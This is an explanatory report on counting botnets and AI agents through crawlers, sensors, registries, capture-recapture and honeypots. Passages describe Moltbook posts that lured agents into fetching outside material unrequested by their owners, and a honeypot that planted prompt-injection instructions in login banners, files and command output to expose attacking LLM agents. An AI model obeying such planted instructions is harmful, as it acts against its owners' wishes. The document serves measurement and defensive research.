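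Other false members came from poisoning, in which somebody floods a network with invented entries, for example to stop bots from finding their orders. On 10 March 2008, Stormdrain suddenly received messages from about 5,000 forged addresses, none of which answered its messages.

Many of the people interfering with Storm were probably researchers. On 4 April 2008, Kanich and colleagues listed seven other parties on the encrypted network. One in Germany was flooding it with thousands of fake addresses, and one on the US East Coast was using 257 IDs behind a single address. Stormdrain added to the confusion by using a new random ID in every message, which would have made it look like millions of bots over time. In *Storm*, Enright, Voelker and colleagues repeat a joke from a security conference that the botnet would eventually shrink to a handful of real bots, with an army of researchers still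 fighting to measure them.

Even with every invalid ID removed, the count would have been too low, because there were more bots than possible IDs. One of Stormdrain's snapshots had 38,630 active bots. If each had picked one of the 32,767 possible IDs at random, they would have used only about 22,700 different IDs, and a count of valid IDs would have missed about two-fifths of the bots.

### How Stormdrain tested for live members

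Stormdrain did not count a machine merely because another machine had listed it. It sent each known peer a message about every 30 seconds and sorted the peers by their replies:

- A peer that had not yet replied was new.
- A peer that replied became live.
- A live peer became active, and entered the main count, once it had answered enough messages of different kinds.
- A peer that stayed silent for 15 minutes became dead, and Stormdrain later removed it if it remained silent.

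Stormdrain also removed any peer that announced new addresses faster than a real Storm bot would, or that listed too many impossible addresses, such as those reserved for private networks. It allowed a few impossible addresses because real bots passed them on without checking.

In a snapshot from 20 February 2008, Stormdrain had records of 290,262 peers, including those it had removed in the previous two hours. Only 38,630 were active, so counting every record would have made the botnet seem more than seven times as large.

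Kanich and colleagues used the flawed ID generator to check these tests. If many impostors had passed, many of the active peers would have had IDs that Storm could not produce. Nearly all the active peers had valid IDs, so the tests worked well. This check works only if the other parties hadn't discovered the flaw, since an impostor who knew about it could choose a valid ID. A laboratory machine that a researcher had deliberately infected would also pass the check, because it runs the real malware.

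Strict tests can exclude real bots too, especially those behind NAT. A home router lets replies in for only a short time after a device inside has sent a message. Early versions of Stormdrain did not answer the bots that contacted it, so routers soon blocked its messages and the bots appeared dead. On 28 January 2008, Kanich and colleagues changed Stormdrain to reply, and to choose IDs close to numbers that many bots were searching for, so that more bots would contact it. The active count rose by 64 per cent, from 22,833 the day before to 37,472 the day after, which an outsider who saw only the counts could have mistaken for growth in Storm itself.

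### A hundred times too few Sality bots

Using sensors, which wait for bots to contact them, made an even larger difference in Sality. Rossow and colleagues planted sensors in seven botnets, waited three weeks for the bots to spread the sensors' addresses, and then ran sensors and crawlers together for 24 hours in November 2012. The table gives the IP address counts for four of the seven botnets.

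| Botnet | Addresses the crawler heard of | Addresses that answered the crawler | Addresses that contacted the sensor | Sensor total divided by answers to the crawler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sality, version 3 | 22,351 | 8,244 | 912,090 | 110.6 |
| Sality, version 4 | 2,113 | 846 | 95,809 | 113.3 |
| Zeus | 63,976 | 8,306 | 193,495 | 23.3 |
| ZeroAccess, largest of four networks by crawler answers | 346,069 | 92,531 | 438,511 | 4.7 |

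Sality bots list only machines that accept contact from outside, so a crawler can't learn about the others. ZeroAccess bots list any address, including those of bots behind NAT, so the ZeroAccess crawler missed far fewer bots. No single correction works for both botnets. Multiplying the ZeroAccess crawler's count by Sality's factor of 110.6 would give more than 10 million addresses, 23 times the number that contacted the sensor.

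The crawler's longer list of unconfirmed addresses was not a good substitute for a sensor. In the four ZeroAccess networks, the sensor logged 54 to 79 per cent of the addresses that peers had reported to the crawler. Rossow and colleagues think many of the rest were invalid.

The sensors also missed some real bots, logging between 87.1 and 98.5 per cent of the addresses that had answered the crawler. Their coverage of one ZeroAccess network may have been lower, because the published percentage is 91.9 but the published counts, 35,654 out of 50,684, give 70 per cent. These percentages describe only bots that accept contact from outside. Sensors might find a larger or smaller share of the bots behind NAT, and estimating how many bots both methods missed requires capture-recapture.

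Anyone can send a sensor a message, so its log can contain entries that don't come from bots. Rossow and colleagues found two other parties crawling Zeus under random IDs and excluded them. In the newer version of ZeroAccess, the sensor could check the addresses that contacted it by requesting their peer lists while their routers still let its messages through, and 98 per cent answered. Few of those addresses can have been forged, but one machine could still appear under several. In Zeus, which gives each bot a lasting ID, the 193,495 addresses represented only about 140,000 bots.

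### Hajime's 10.5 million keys

Devices infected by Hajime, such as routers and cameras, find one another through BitTorrent's public directory. To get a file, a bot calculates a number from the date and the file's name, then looks up that number to find the addresses of bots that offer the file. In *Measurement and Analysis of Hajime, a Peer-to-peer IoT Botnet*, Herwig, Harvey and colleagues calculated the same numbers and searched the directory every 16 minutes for four months in 2018. A directory machine with a long list of addresses returns only a random part of it, so the researchers kept asking until replies with no new addresses were at least three times as common as replies with new ones.

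They then connected to each address. A real Hajime bot replied with a cryptographic key, so they didn't confuse bots with file-sharers, as had happened with Storm. They collected 10,536,174 different keys.

The 10.5 million keys overstate the number of infected devices, because a bot creates a new key when its device restarts and is reinfected, or when the malware's main program updates itself. A device that went through this once a day would have produced 126 keys during the study. Herwig and colleagues found only about 40,000 bots in a typical 20-minute period before late March. The count peaked at 95,746, shortly after the operator added a new way of breaking into routers.

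The live count avoids most of the double counting because a bot normally has only one key at a time. It is probably somewhat low, since it leaves out bots the researchers failed to connect to. Neither figure gives the four-month footprint, because measuring that would require linking each device's successive keys.

IP addresses don't provide that link. Over the same ten days in March, Herwig and colleagues recorded about 0.75 keys per address in Brazil but 20 per address in South Korea. Restarts may not be the main cause of key turnover. Earlier research found that home routers restart less often in rich countries, yet keys in the United States lasted less time than those in Brazil or India.

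### Personal agents have no neighbours

Most personal AI agents don't need contact with one another. An OpenClaw gateway, for example, would work just as well if it were the only copy. A crawler that reached one gateway would have no list of others to request, so finding exposed gateways with a scanner doesn't help locate the hidden ones.

Some providers advertise their agents so that customers or other agents can find them. Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that Google released in April 2025, lets agents from different organisations give one another tasks. A provider describes its agent in an agent card, a file stored at a standard location on the provider's website. The card lists the agent's name, its skills and the address for sending it requests.

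Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026), in *We Have All the Cards*, looked for cards at 36.1 million domains and found 310 valid ones, about one per 116,000 domains. Cards don't list neighbours and A2A has no discovery system of its own, so the researchers had no graph to crawl and had to try every domain in a public index of the web.

The 310 cards are not an estimate of how many agents exist, because such a search misses agents on private networks and any whose cards are stored elsewhere. *Beyond DNS* (2025), which proposes a directory of agents, gives an older file name for the cards, so a search for only the current name would also miss any providers still using the old one. The paper describes the cards as best suited to agents on servers whose addresses rarely change, which excludes most assistants on home computers.

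A card is also weak evidence that an agent is running. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues studied whether cards contained deceptive text and judged only the text. A company could shut down its agent and leave the card online for years.

### Complete registries with few working agents

ERC-8004 is a standard for registering agents on a blockchain, a ledger that anyone can read. A count of these registrations can be complete because each one leaves a permanent record. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected all 173,473 registrations on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026.

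Most entries did not lead to a usable service. On Ethereum, 53 per cent had no link to a file describing the agent. Only 3 per cent had both a valid file and at least one declared service, compared with 4 per cent on BNB Smart Chain and 15 per cent on Base. Across the three chains, about 12,000 of the 173,473 entries had both. Even this number may be too high as a count of running agents, because an entry qualified if its file declared a service, whether or not the service answered. The abstract nevertheless calls the services live.

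Many entries came from bulk registration. On Ethereum, 446 transactions created 15,607 entries, almost half the total. Counting owners instead of entries would reduce this inflation, but it would still count some people many times. *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025) reports that some people create many wallets and register one agent with each, probably to collect free tokens.

Repeated descriptions help reveal both patterns. Xiong and colleagues found only 14,530 different texts among the usable descriptions of 98,702 agents, and the 50 most common texts covered 77.3 per cent of those agents. But identical text doesn't prove that two entries are the same agent, since a company may sell thousands of separate agents from one template.

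### Accounts on Moltbook

Researchers can also collect the accounts on Moltbook. In January 2026, the security company Wiz found that anyone could access the site's database. According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, the database held 1.5 million registered agents but only about 17,000 human owners, or 88 agents per owner. Anyone could register more agents with a simple script, and people could post as agents. The true number of owners may have been higher, because linking an agent to a person was optional, according to *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026).

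Counting only accounts that have posted or commented removes most of the empty ones. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) found 184,909 such accounts, about 12 per cent of those registered at the time. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) found 175,036 agents in a 61-day crawl that ended on 29 March. The paper warns that nobody can tell from the data whether an account belongs to an independent agent, an agent under close human direction or a person.

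*Behind the Prompt* (2026) treats Moltbook's agents as verified because their owners claim them through accounts on X. Claiming an agent links it to an X account but doesn't show what writes the posts. *When Agents Talk* (2026) reports that people got around the site's agent verification to run spam campaigns. The busiest account in *Form Without Function* performed 58,995 actions with a median gap of 0.012 seconds between them, which suggests that a script sent them in batches.

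Activity on Moltbook is also a poor guide to whether an agent still exists. *Form Without Function* found that 92.7 per cent of agents with at least five actions stopped acting on the site within its 40-day window. Some owners may have deleted their agents, but others may only have removed the Moltbook skill, and those agents could still be doing other work, such as sorting mail.

The Decoder describes an experiment that worked somewhat like a sensor node. Researchers wrote Moltbook posts designed to attract agents, and hundreds of agents then fetched material from an outside source. A fetch is better evidence than an account because some program must have been running to make it. But the experiment could detect only agents that read the posts and acted on them. It also made agents do something their owners had not requested, so it would be hard to justify as a routine way of counting.

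### From a listing to a running agent

An observer could adapt Stormdrain's tests to check a directory of agents by sending each service several kinds of request, repeating them later, and removing entries that never respond. The next table shows what each piece of evidence would establish.

| Evidence | What it establishes | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| A registry entry | Someone registered an identity | Whether an agent ever existed |
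| A valid card or registration file | Someone described a service | Whether the service still runs |
| A reply in the correct protocol | A server is running | Whether an AI agent is behind it |
| A correct answer to an unfamiliar task | A person or program can do the task | Whether other entries lead to the same agent |
| A recent post | Someone or something controls the account | Whether a person, a script or an agent wrote it |

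None of this evidence shows how closely the owner supervises the agent.

Testing can also create some of the agents it finds. Suppose a directory lists 1,000 services, and each starts an agent when a request arrives and stops it after replying. If customers use only 20 of them on a given day, a crawler that tests all 1,000 will find 1,000 working agents but will have started at least 980 of them. Its count is fair for available services but overstates how many agents would have run without the test. To separate the two, the crawler would have to identify itself in its requests so that operators could exclude those requests from their logs.

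Test accounts cause a more lasting error. The Daily Wire reports that Gal Nagli of Wiz had registered about 500,000 of Moltbook's 1.5 million accounts. If that is correct, a third of the total came from one researcher demonstrating how easily anyone could inflate it. The researchers described in The Decoder also created several accounts and used them to vote for their own posts. A later crawl would have counted these accounts along with everyone else's.

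Researchers can limit the damage by publishing the names of their test accounts and deleting them afterwards. Other impostors won't, and Kanich and colleagues concluded that no test can always tell a bot from a careful enough imitation. They recommend that anyone who publishes a botnet's size explain how the count separates bots from other users of the same protocol, and give independent evidence that each ID is lasting and unique. Moltbook's total would have failed on both points, since the site didn't check that an account belonged to an AI agent or stop one person from registering thousands.

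## Estimate the unseen members by capture-recapture

When Rossow and colleagues ran crawlers and sensors in the same botnets, each method found bots that the other missed. Some bots must have escaped both, and capture-recapture estimates how many from the overlap between the two lists. Ecologists developed the technique to count animals. They catch some, mark them and release them, then check how many in a second catch are marked.

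### From an overlap to a total

Suppose a botnet has N members, each with a lasting ID. A sinkhole's log lists n₁ of them, a spam filter's log lists n₂, and m bots are in both. If the spam log is a fair sample of the botnet, the share of it that also appears in the sinkhole log should be about the same as the sinkhole log's share of the whole botnet:

m / n₂ = n₁ / N

Solving for N gives the Lincoln-Petersen estimate:

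N = n₁ × n₂ / m

If the sinkhole log contains 1,000 bots, the spam log contains 800, and 200 are in both, the sinkhole caught a quarter of the bots in the spam log. It therefore caught about a quarter of the whole botnet, so the total is about 4,000. The two logs contain 1,600 different bots, which leaves about 2,400 unseen.

The formula tends to give too high a figure when the overlap is small. Take a botnet of 100 bots and two lists of 20, which should have about four bots in common. If by chance they have only two, the estimate is 200, which is 100 too many. If they have six, it is 67, only 33 too few. If they have none, the formula gives no answer at all. Chapman's correction removes most of this bias:

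N = (n₁ + 1) × (n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

For the lists of 20, the correction gives an estimate of 146 with an overlap of two and 440 with no overlap. For the larger logs, it gives 3,988 instead of 4,000, so the correction makes little difference once the overlap reaches the hundreds.

### Four assumptions

The Lincoln-Petersen estimate depends on four assumptions, and each can fail in ways that matter for botnets.

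| Assumption | How it can fail | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The population is closed | Some bots disappear and new ones join between the two lists | Too high |
| The lists are independent | One blocklist copies entries from another | Too low |
| Every member has the same chance of capture | Both lists favour the most active bots | Too low |
| Matching is correct | One bot has a different address on each list | Too high |
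| | Two bots share an address and look like one | Usually too low |

Unequal chances can also make the estimate too high if the lists favour different members. Servers often answer pings, which are short test messages, while home computers are more likely to visit websites. So a list of machines that answered pings and a list of website visitors could overlap less than chance predicts.

Only one of the two lists has to give every member the same chance of appearing on it, provided the lists are otherwise independent. If one list is a random tenth of a botnet, it will include about a tenth of any other list, however biased that list is.

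The sensor logged 912,090 addresses for version 3 of Sality. Rossow and colleagues' sensors caught 87.1 to 98.5 per cent of the addresses that answered a crawler. If the sensor for version 3 caught the same share of all members, the total was between about 926,000 and 1.05 million addresses. The share may be different for bots behind NAT.

### Two lists of 20,000 agents

Suppose there are 20,000 AI agents and two observers each compile a list of them. 5,000 agents are conspicuous, perhaps because they browse the web all day, and each has a 50 per cent chance of appearing on each list. The other 15,000 mostly sort mail, and each has a 2 per cent chance. The lists are otherwise independent, and the observers match entries between the lists without error.

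| Group | Agents | On each list | On both lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous | 5,000 | 2,500 | 1,250 |
| Inconspicuous | 15,000 | 300 | 6 |
| Total | 20,000 | 2,800 | 1,256 |

The estimate is 2,800 × 2,800 / 1,256, or about 6,240, which is under a third of the true number. Nearly all the agents found in both samples are conspicuous, so the calculation mostly measures the size of that group.

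The usual confidence interval gives no warning of this. With Chapman's correction, the standard error is

√[ (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)(n₁ − m)(n₂ − m) / ((m + 1)²(m + 2)) ]

which comes to 97 here. The 95 per cent interval therefore runs from about 6,050 to 6,430. It allows for luck in which agents reach the lists, but not for the difference between the groups.

If the observers could tell the groups apart, they could estimate each one separately, getting 5,000 and 15,000. However, the second figure depends on only six matches. With three matches it would be 30,000, and with nine it would be 10,000.

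Now suppose the observers miss half the matches, perhaps because many agents have a different identifier on each list. The overlap falls to 628 and the estimate doubles to about 12,480. This is closer to the truth only because one error partly cancels the other. If the observers then improved their matching, the estimate would get worse, so a plausible total is not evidence that the lists were matched well.

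### What additional lists can correct

With more lists, researchers can use the number of times each member appears. The statistician Anne Chao derived a lower bound on the unseen members from f₁, the number seen exactly once, and f₂, the number seen exactly twice:

unseen members ≥ f₁² / (2 × f₂)

The bound comes from the Poisson distribution, which describes how often independent random events occur. If an agent is sighted λ times on average, the probabilities of zero, one and two sightings are e^(−λ), λe^(−λ) and λ²e^(−λ)/2. The square of the second probability is twice the product of the other two. If every agent had the same λ, f₁² would therefore equal 2 × f₀ × f₂ on average, where f₀ is the number of agents never seen. If λ varies between agents, f₁² is smaller than that, so f₀ must be larger than f₁²/(2f₂). When the number of lists, t, is small, the bound should be multiplied by (t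 − 1)/t.

The bound allows for agents that are hard to see, but not for matching errors. If observers fail to match an agent that appears on two lists, they count it as two agents seen once each. This raises f₁ and lowers f₂, so the estimated minimum can exceed the true total.

Log-linear models instead try to measure the dependence between lists. With three lists, an agent can have eight capture histories, from 111 (on all three) to 000 (on none). Researchers can count seven of these groups and want to know the size of the eighth. The model describes the expected size of each group, Z, as

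log Z = u + u₁i + u₂j + u₃k + u₁₂ij + u₁₃ik + u₂₃jk

Here i, j and k are each 1 if the agent is on the first, second or third list, respectively, and 0 if it isn't. The terms u₁, u₂ and u₃ reflect how many agents are on each list, while u₁₂, u₁₃ and u₂₃ reflect how strongly being on one list is associated with being on another. For an agent on no list, every term except u drops out, so the estimated number of unseen agents is e^u.

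A third list makes this possible because researchers know all of its members, including those on neither of the other lists. Within that group they can measure how strongly the first two lists go together. They then assume that the link is equally strong among agents that aren't on the third list. If the model includes every pair, the estimate is

Z₀₀₀ = (Z₁₁₁ × Z₁₀₀ × Z₀₁₀ × Z₀₀₁) / (Z₁₁₀ × Z₁₀₁ × Z₀₁₁)

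The table applies these methods to the 20,000 agents. Each additional list has the same 50 and 2 per cent chances of capture, except for the random sample in the last row. The figures leave out random variation.

| Data | Method | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| Two lists | Lincoln-Petersen | 6,240 |
| Two lists, half the matches missed | Lincoln-Petersen | 12,480 |
| Three lists | Chao's lower bound | 6,580 |
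| Three lists | Log-linear model with all pairs | 7,150 |
| Ten lists | Chao's lower bound | 14,250 |
| One list and a random sample of 2,000 agents | Lincoln-Petersen | 20,000 |

The log-linear model does little better than two lists because the third list has the same bias. About nine-tenths of its members are conspicuous, so it adds little information about the others. A random sample would give a far better estimate. Its 95 per cent interval would run from roughly 18,000 to 22,000. That is more than ten times as wide as the interval from the two biased lists, but it would include the true number. Getting one random sample is therefore likely to improve an estimate more than collecting several lists with the same bias.

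### Counting the internet addresses in use

In *Estimating IPv4 address space usage with capture-recapture* (2013), Zander, Andrew and Armitage estimated that at least 950 million to 1.09 billion IPv4 addresses were in use. They developed the method further in *Capturing Ghosts* (2014), where the "ghosts" are active addresses missing from every list. By mid-2014 their lists held about 750 million addresses, and they estimated a total of 1.1 to 1.2 billion.

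Their follow-up, *Collaborative and Privacy-Preserving Estimation of IP Address Space Utilisation* (2017), combined nine lists of addresses from July 2013 to December 2014. The smallest held 8.8 million addresses from which people had edited Wikipedia, and the largest of known size held 541.5 million that answered pings. Other lists covered spam senders, online gamers and Netflix customers.

Two of the four assumptions caused little trouble. The researchers could match addresses exactly because they needed to know only whether an address was in use, not who used it. They also treated the population as closed because the lists covered broadly the same period, and an address that came into use halfway through still counted as used during that period.

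The other two assumptions failed. Most pairs of lists overlapped more than chance would predict, partly because several lists mainly caught home computers. Zander and colleagues therefore used log-linear models, keeping only the terms that improved the fit enough to justify the added complexity. The choice of terms affects the estimated total, which is usually higher when the model has more positive terms.

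They also tried a latent class model, which uses the data to divide addresses into groups with different chances of capture. One of its seven groups appeared to consist of servers. This kind of model suits populations like the 20,000 agents, but it needs enough lists to separate the groups, and it tends to overestimate the total when there are many groups.

The nine lists together held 842 million different addresses. The log-linear model estimated a total of 1.17 billion and the latent class model 1.24 billion, so roughly 30 per cent of the addresses in use were on none of the lists. Zander and colleagues also repeated the estimate nine times, leaving out a different list each time. The results had a standard deviation of about 110 million, but only 45 million among the versions that included the pings, so the estimate depended heavily on that one list.

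For seven networks, the researchers could compare their estimates with figures from the operators. The log-linear estimates were up to ten times closer to those figures than the number of addresses observed. But for most of the networks, the operators gave the peak number of addresses in use at one time, while the method estimates how many were used over a year. The estimates matched best for the two networks whose operators knew the yearly number.

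*Beyond Counting*, by Richter, Smaragdakis and colleagues, provides a better check. They used the logs of a content delivery network that handled almost 3 trillion requests a day, and found 1.2 billion different addresses during 2015, close to the estimate for the end of 2014. This supports the method, but the log missed some addresses. In October 2015, about 8 per cent of the addresses found in either the log or a set of ping scans had answered pings but did not appear in the log. The earlier estimate may therefore be somewhat low, as Zander and colleagues suspected.

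The count also depends on the time window. Richter and colleagues recorded an average of 655 million addresses a day and 790 million a week. The 1.2 billion figure is the number of addresses seen over a year, and neither study estimated how many machines used them.

### Few studies of bots

Researchers have rarely applied capture-recapture to bots directly. *Hierarchical Models for Indirect Observation in Botnet Population Estimation* (Weaver, 2010) cites only three capture-recapture studies, and judging by their titles, two of them concern other network problems. The third study estimated the number of bots using a research laboratory's 2,560 decoy addresses, which recorded any machine that contacted them. The researchers split the decoys in half, treated the scanning machines that reached each half as a list, and applied the Lincoln-Petersen formula. For one attack in August 2006, they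 estimated 3,100 bots.

They compared seven of these estimates with others based partly on scan reports from elsewhere on the internet. Five of the seven pairs agreed to within 8 per cent, and the largest gap was about 25 per cent. But both sets of estimates used the laboratory's own list, so both could contain the same error. Bots that scan quickly are more likely to appear on every list, which would make both sets of estimates too low.

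Weaver argues that simple capture-recapture works poorly for botnets because their populations are open, some members are easier to detect than others, and observers see addresses instead of machines. For example, 100 infected computers may share one address. If each has a 2 per cent chance of being detected, an observer has an 87 per cent chance of detecting that address. In another case, 100 computers may take turns using one address when only one of them is infected, so an observer can detect the address only while the infected computer is using it.

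Weaver therefore proposed a different approach for Conficker-C, a version of the Conficker worm that spread in March 2009. Infected computers looked for other members by contacting random internet addresses in a recognisable pattern. Weaver had data from a network that covered about 0.15 per cent of all IPv4 addresses, and modelled how often one infected computer would contact an address in that network.

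The model uses a Poisson distribution. If a computer sends an average of λ contacts an hour and the observer monitors a share δ of all addresses, the number of contacts the observer records, y, follows

y ~ Poisson(λ × δ)

In a laboratory test that Weaver cites, an infected computer settled at about 200 contacts every five minutes, or 2,400 an hour. The observer would record an average of 3.6 of those 2,400 contacts and would miss the computer in about 3 per cent of hours. If every active computer scanned at this rate, 36,000 recorded contacts in an hour would mean 10,000 active computers, however many addresses they used.

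The scanning rate was not constant, though. In the same test, the computer began at 1,000 to 2,000 contacts every five minutes, so the same 36,000 contacts could come from just 1,000 to 2,000 computers that had recently started. Weaver's model therefore places each computer in one of three states every hour: off, in a burst of scanning, or returning to its normal rate. The chances of moving between them depend partly on the time of day. During the return, a fixed fraction α of the excess remains after each hour:

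new rate = normal rate + α × (previous rate − normal rate)

If the normal rate is 3.6 recorded contacts an hour and α is 0.5, the three hours after a burst of 18 would average 10.8, 7.2 and 5.4 contacts. Weaver planned to estimate these values with Bayesian methods and to add a model of how machines share and change addresses. The work is a dissertation proposal, so it describes the method but gives no final population estimate.

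This approach depends on all the bots running the same scanning code, so it would suit AI agents only where one harness makes requests on a fixed schedule.

### Which lists of agents to compare

To use capture-recapture on AI agents, an observer needs lists whose members can be matched and that don't all over-represent the same agents. The next table gives some candidates. The dependence between lists would have to be measured, so the table gives only a judgement based on how each list arises.

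| Pair of lists | Probable dependence | Possible common identifier |
|---|---|---|
| Agent visitors to two online shops | Strongly positive, as both attract shopping agents | A signed agent identity, where one exists |
| Moltbook accounts and exposed OpenClaw gateways | Positive, as both favour enthusiasts and agents that run all day | None that outsiders can normally read |
| Agents in company data centres and agents on home connections | Strongly negative, as few agents belong to both | An ID stored with the agent's files |
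| Update checks and automated accounts at a messaging service, for one harness | Possibly weak | The messaging account's ID, if the harness reported it |
| A random survey of hosts and any other list | None, if every host has the same chance of selection and owners respond | An ID that the owner agrees to share |

Update checks and messaging accounts are a promising pair because an owner's choice of messaging service may have little to do with whether the harness checks for updates. The messaging service would have to distinguish agents running on that harness from other agents, since counting agents that could never appear in the update log would inflate the estimate.

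IP addresses are a poor way to match agents between samples. If each agent's home address changes every midnight and the agent visits each of two websites once a week, on random days, only one agent in seven will have the same address at both. Matching by address would then make the estimate seven times too high. In a data centre, a thousand agents behind one gateway could look like a single match. Comparing addresses only within the same hour reduces the error from changing addresses but not the error from shared ones.

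Other identifiers have different weaknesses. An owner's email address identifies a person, who may have several agents. A fingerprint of the harness or model doesn't distinguish individual agents if thousands of them share it. A random ID stored with the agent's files would be better.

Such an ID would also let companies follow an agent across services and learn about its owner. Zander and colleagues faced a similar problem with Netflix, which could not simply hand over its customers' addresses. Their solution was for each organisation to encrypt its list with a secret key, shuffle it and pass it on for the others to encrypt. The encryption treats each address as a number and raises it to a secret power, so the order doesn't matter:

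(address^A)^B = (address^B)^A

The calculation keeps only the remainder after division by a large prime number, which makes it impractical to reverse. Once every organisation has encrypted every list, an address that was on two lists has the same encrypted form on both. The organisations can then count the matches without learning which addresses they are, though they do learn the sizes of the lists and overlaps.

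This protocol would be harder to use with lists of agents. The encrypted forms match only if the identifiers are identical, so a small difference in how two companies record an ID would hide every match. A dishonest participant could also submit a few real IDs in a list of mostly invented ones to learn whether those agents are on another participant's list. Zander and colleagues can prevent this for IPv4 because participants can agree on a set of valid addresses and check each list against it. Doing the same for random agent IDs would require a central register, which would create another privacy risk.

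Observers can save computing time by taking the same random sample of identifiers from every list. With about a billion addresses, a 1 per cent sample usually changed the estimate by less than 2 per cent. In the example with 20,000 agents, the same sampling rate would leave only about 13 matches, so observers should use the full lists.

Even with perfect matching, the estimate covers only agents that could have appeared on a list. An agent that never contacts an outside service cannot be captured, and its absence does not change the overlap between lists.

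### Agents that exist for minutes

An agent that runs for ten minutes a day remains in the population while it is inactive, but one created for a single ten-minute task leaves when the task ends. Large numbers of these short-lived agents violate the assumption of a closed population.

Suppose 10,000 agents are running at any moment. Of these, 1,000 run permanently, and the other 9,000 each run for ten minutes before a new agent replaces them. One observer lists a random 20 per cent of the running agents at noon on Monday, and another does the same at noon on Friday. Each list has 2,000 agents, but only permanent agents can be on both, so the expected overlap is 40. This gives a Lincoln-Petersen estimate of 100,000, which matches neither the live population of 10,000 nor the week's footprint of more than 9 million.

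Collecting both lists over the same period, which was the IPv4 study's solution, would not be enough here because a ten-minute agent has much less time to get onto either list than one that runs all week. Most matches would again be permanent agents, and the estimate could miss most of the footprint.

Open-population models allow members to join and leave. The best known, the Jolly-Seber model, needs at least three rounds of observation and an ID that lasts between them. Suppose an observer records 500 agents on each of three days. Of the 500 seen on day 2, 100 were also seen on day 1, and 100 appear again on day 3. Another 40 agents appear on days 1 and 3 but not on day 2, so they must have existed on day 2 without being recorded.

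An agent seen on day 2 had a one in five chance of appearing on day 3. If the day 1 agents that were present but missed on day 2 had the same chance, the 40 that reappeared represent 200. Together with the 100 that the observer did see, 300 of the day 1 agents still existed on day 2. In general,

M = m + z × n / r

where M is the number of previously seen agents still present, n is the number seen on day 2, m is how many of those were seen before, r is how many of the n appear later, and z is the number seen before and after day 2 but not on it. The live population on day 2 is then

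N = n × M / m

which gives 500 × 300 / 100, or 1,500 agents. Applying Lincoln-Petersen to days 1 and 2 would have given 2,500. The model also shows that 300 of the 500 agents seen on day 1, or 60 per cent, survived until day 2. It can't estimate the population on the first or last day without further assumptions.

It still assumes that all agents present have the same chance of being recorded and of surviving to the next round. Its basic form also treats departures as permanent, so agents that stop for a while and return can distort the result. Daily rounds are useless for agents that run for only ten minutes. The observer would need several rounds within those ten minutes, and each agent would have to be detectable in more than one of them.

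A company that runs the agents itself can avoid the problem if it logs when each one starts and stops. In the example, 54,000 short-lived agents start every hour and each runs for a sixth of an hour. Multiplying the start rate by the run time gives the live population of 9,000 without matching any lists.

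## Identify agents from attack traffic and behaviour

Many bots attack strangers, who can count them without access to the botnet's servers or peer lists. Researchers often do this with a network telescope, a block of internet addresses that no computer uses. Hardly anyone has a good reason to contact these addresses, so most traffic to them comes from programs trying addresses at random.

### How much of Mirai a telescope detects

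Mirai bots start scanning for new victims as soon as they infect a device. The Mirai data that Böck and colleagues used came from a network telescope covering about 65,000 of the 4.3 billion IPv4 addresses. If a bot picks its targets at random, each packet it sends has a one in 66,000 chance of reaching the telescope.

A bot that sends 25 packets a second sends 180,000 in two hours. The expected number that reach the telescope is

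180,000 × 65,000 / 4,294,967,296 ≈ 2.72

The number of hits follows a Poisson distribution, as in Weaver's model of Conficker, so the chance of no hits is e^(−2.72), or about 6.6 per cent. The telescope should therefore detect about 93 per cent of such bots within two hours. If it records 9,340 of them, dividing by 0.934 gives an estimate of 10,000, which includes the 660 it missed.

Böck and colleagues cite a slightly higher figure, 95 per cent, from the researchers who ran the telescope. The difference may arise because bots skip addresses they have no reason to try, such as those reserved for private networks. Skipping 9 per cent of all addresses would raise a bot's chance of hitting the telescope within two hours to 95 per cent.

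The bot's scanning speed matters much more. At 5 packets a second, the chance of detection in two hours is only 42 per cent. If half of 10,000 bots scanned at 25 packets a second and half at 5, the telescope would record about 6,770. Dividing by 0.934, the chance of detecting one of the faster bots, would give an estimate of 7,250. Short infections also lead to undercounting. A bot that scans at 25 packets a second but crashes after half an hour has a 49 per cent chance of detection, and most Mirai bots lasted only a few hours.

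The telescope's records can give a misleading idea of how fast bots typically send packets. A bot sending 25 packets a second should hit the telescope about once every 44 minutes, but the average gap between hits in the Mirai data was seven minutes (421 seconds). Fast bots produce most of the gaps, so the average mostly reflects their speed rather than that of the slow bots, which the telescope tends to miss. A laboratory test of the malware, like the one Weaver cites for Conficker, is a better source.

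Mirai's traffic also includes an identifier unique to each infection, so researchers can recognise a bot after its address changes. They then mainly have to correct for bots that never reached the telescope.

### Agents choose their targets

This calculation doesn't work for AI agents because they rarely pick addresses at random. A shopping agent visits shops, and a hacking agent usually works on a target its operator has chosen, so neither has any reason to contact an unused address. If a hacking agent does start an ordinary scanning program, the telescope receives that program's packets, but they don't show that an agent launched it.

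An observer therefore has no detection rate with which to estimate the total from a count. Ten agents recorded by a telescope would imply a total of 100 if one agent in ten reached it, and 10 million if one in a million did. If it recorded none, the total could be almost any number.

### Decoys that test their visitors

A honeypot is a decoy system that records whoever attacks it. Unlike a telescope, it replies to visitors, so researchers can use its replies to test whether a visitor is an AI agent.

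*LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr and Volkov, 2025), which first appeared in October 2024, describes an early attempt. The researchers set up fake servers at ten addresses in several countries. The servers accepted logins through SSH, a protocol for controlling remote computers. To attract attackers, the researchers gave the servers sensitive-sounding domain names and listed them in search engines that hackers use.

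Two tests separated agents from other visitors. The first was prompt injection, which means planting instructions in text that a language model will read. Instructions to do something unusual appeared in the login greeting, some files and the output of some commands. One message described a secret command that required the name of the first US president. A conventional attack script would not respond to this, but a person could.

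The second test was response time. In laboratory trials, agents typically replied within 1.7 seconds, while people needed several seconds to read and type. Most conventional scripts were just as fast, so a visitor counted as a confirmed agent only if it both followed the planted instructions and did so quickly.

In about three months, the servers recorded 8,130,731 interactions and eight potential agents, meaning visitors that followed the instructions. One had a median response time of 1.7 seconds. Another often took more than ten seconds between commands, and Reworr and Volkov suspected that it was a person. The project's dashboard, Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot*, later showed 16,629,593 interactions, 14 potential agents and 3 confirmed agents.

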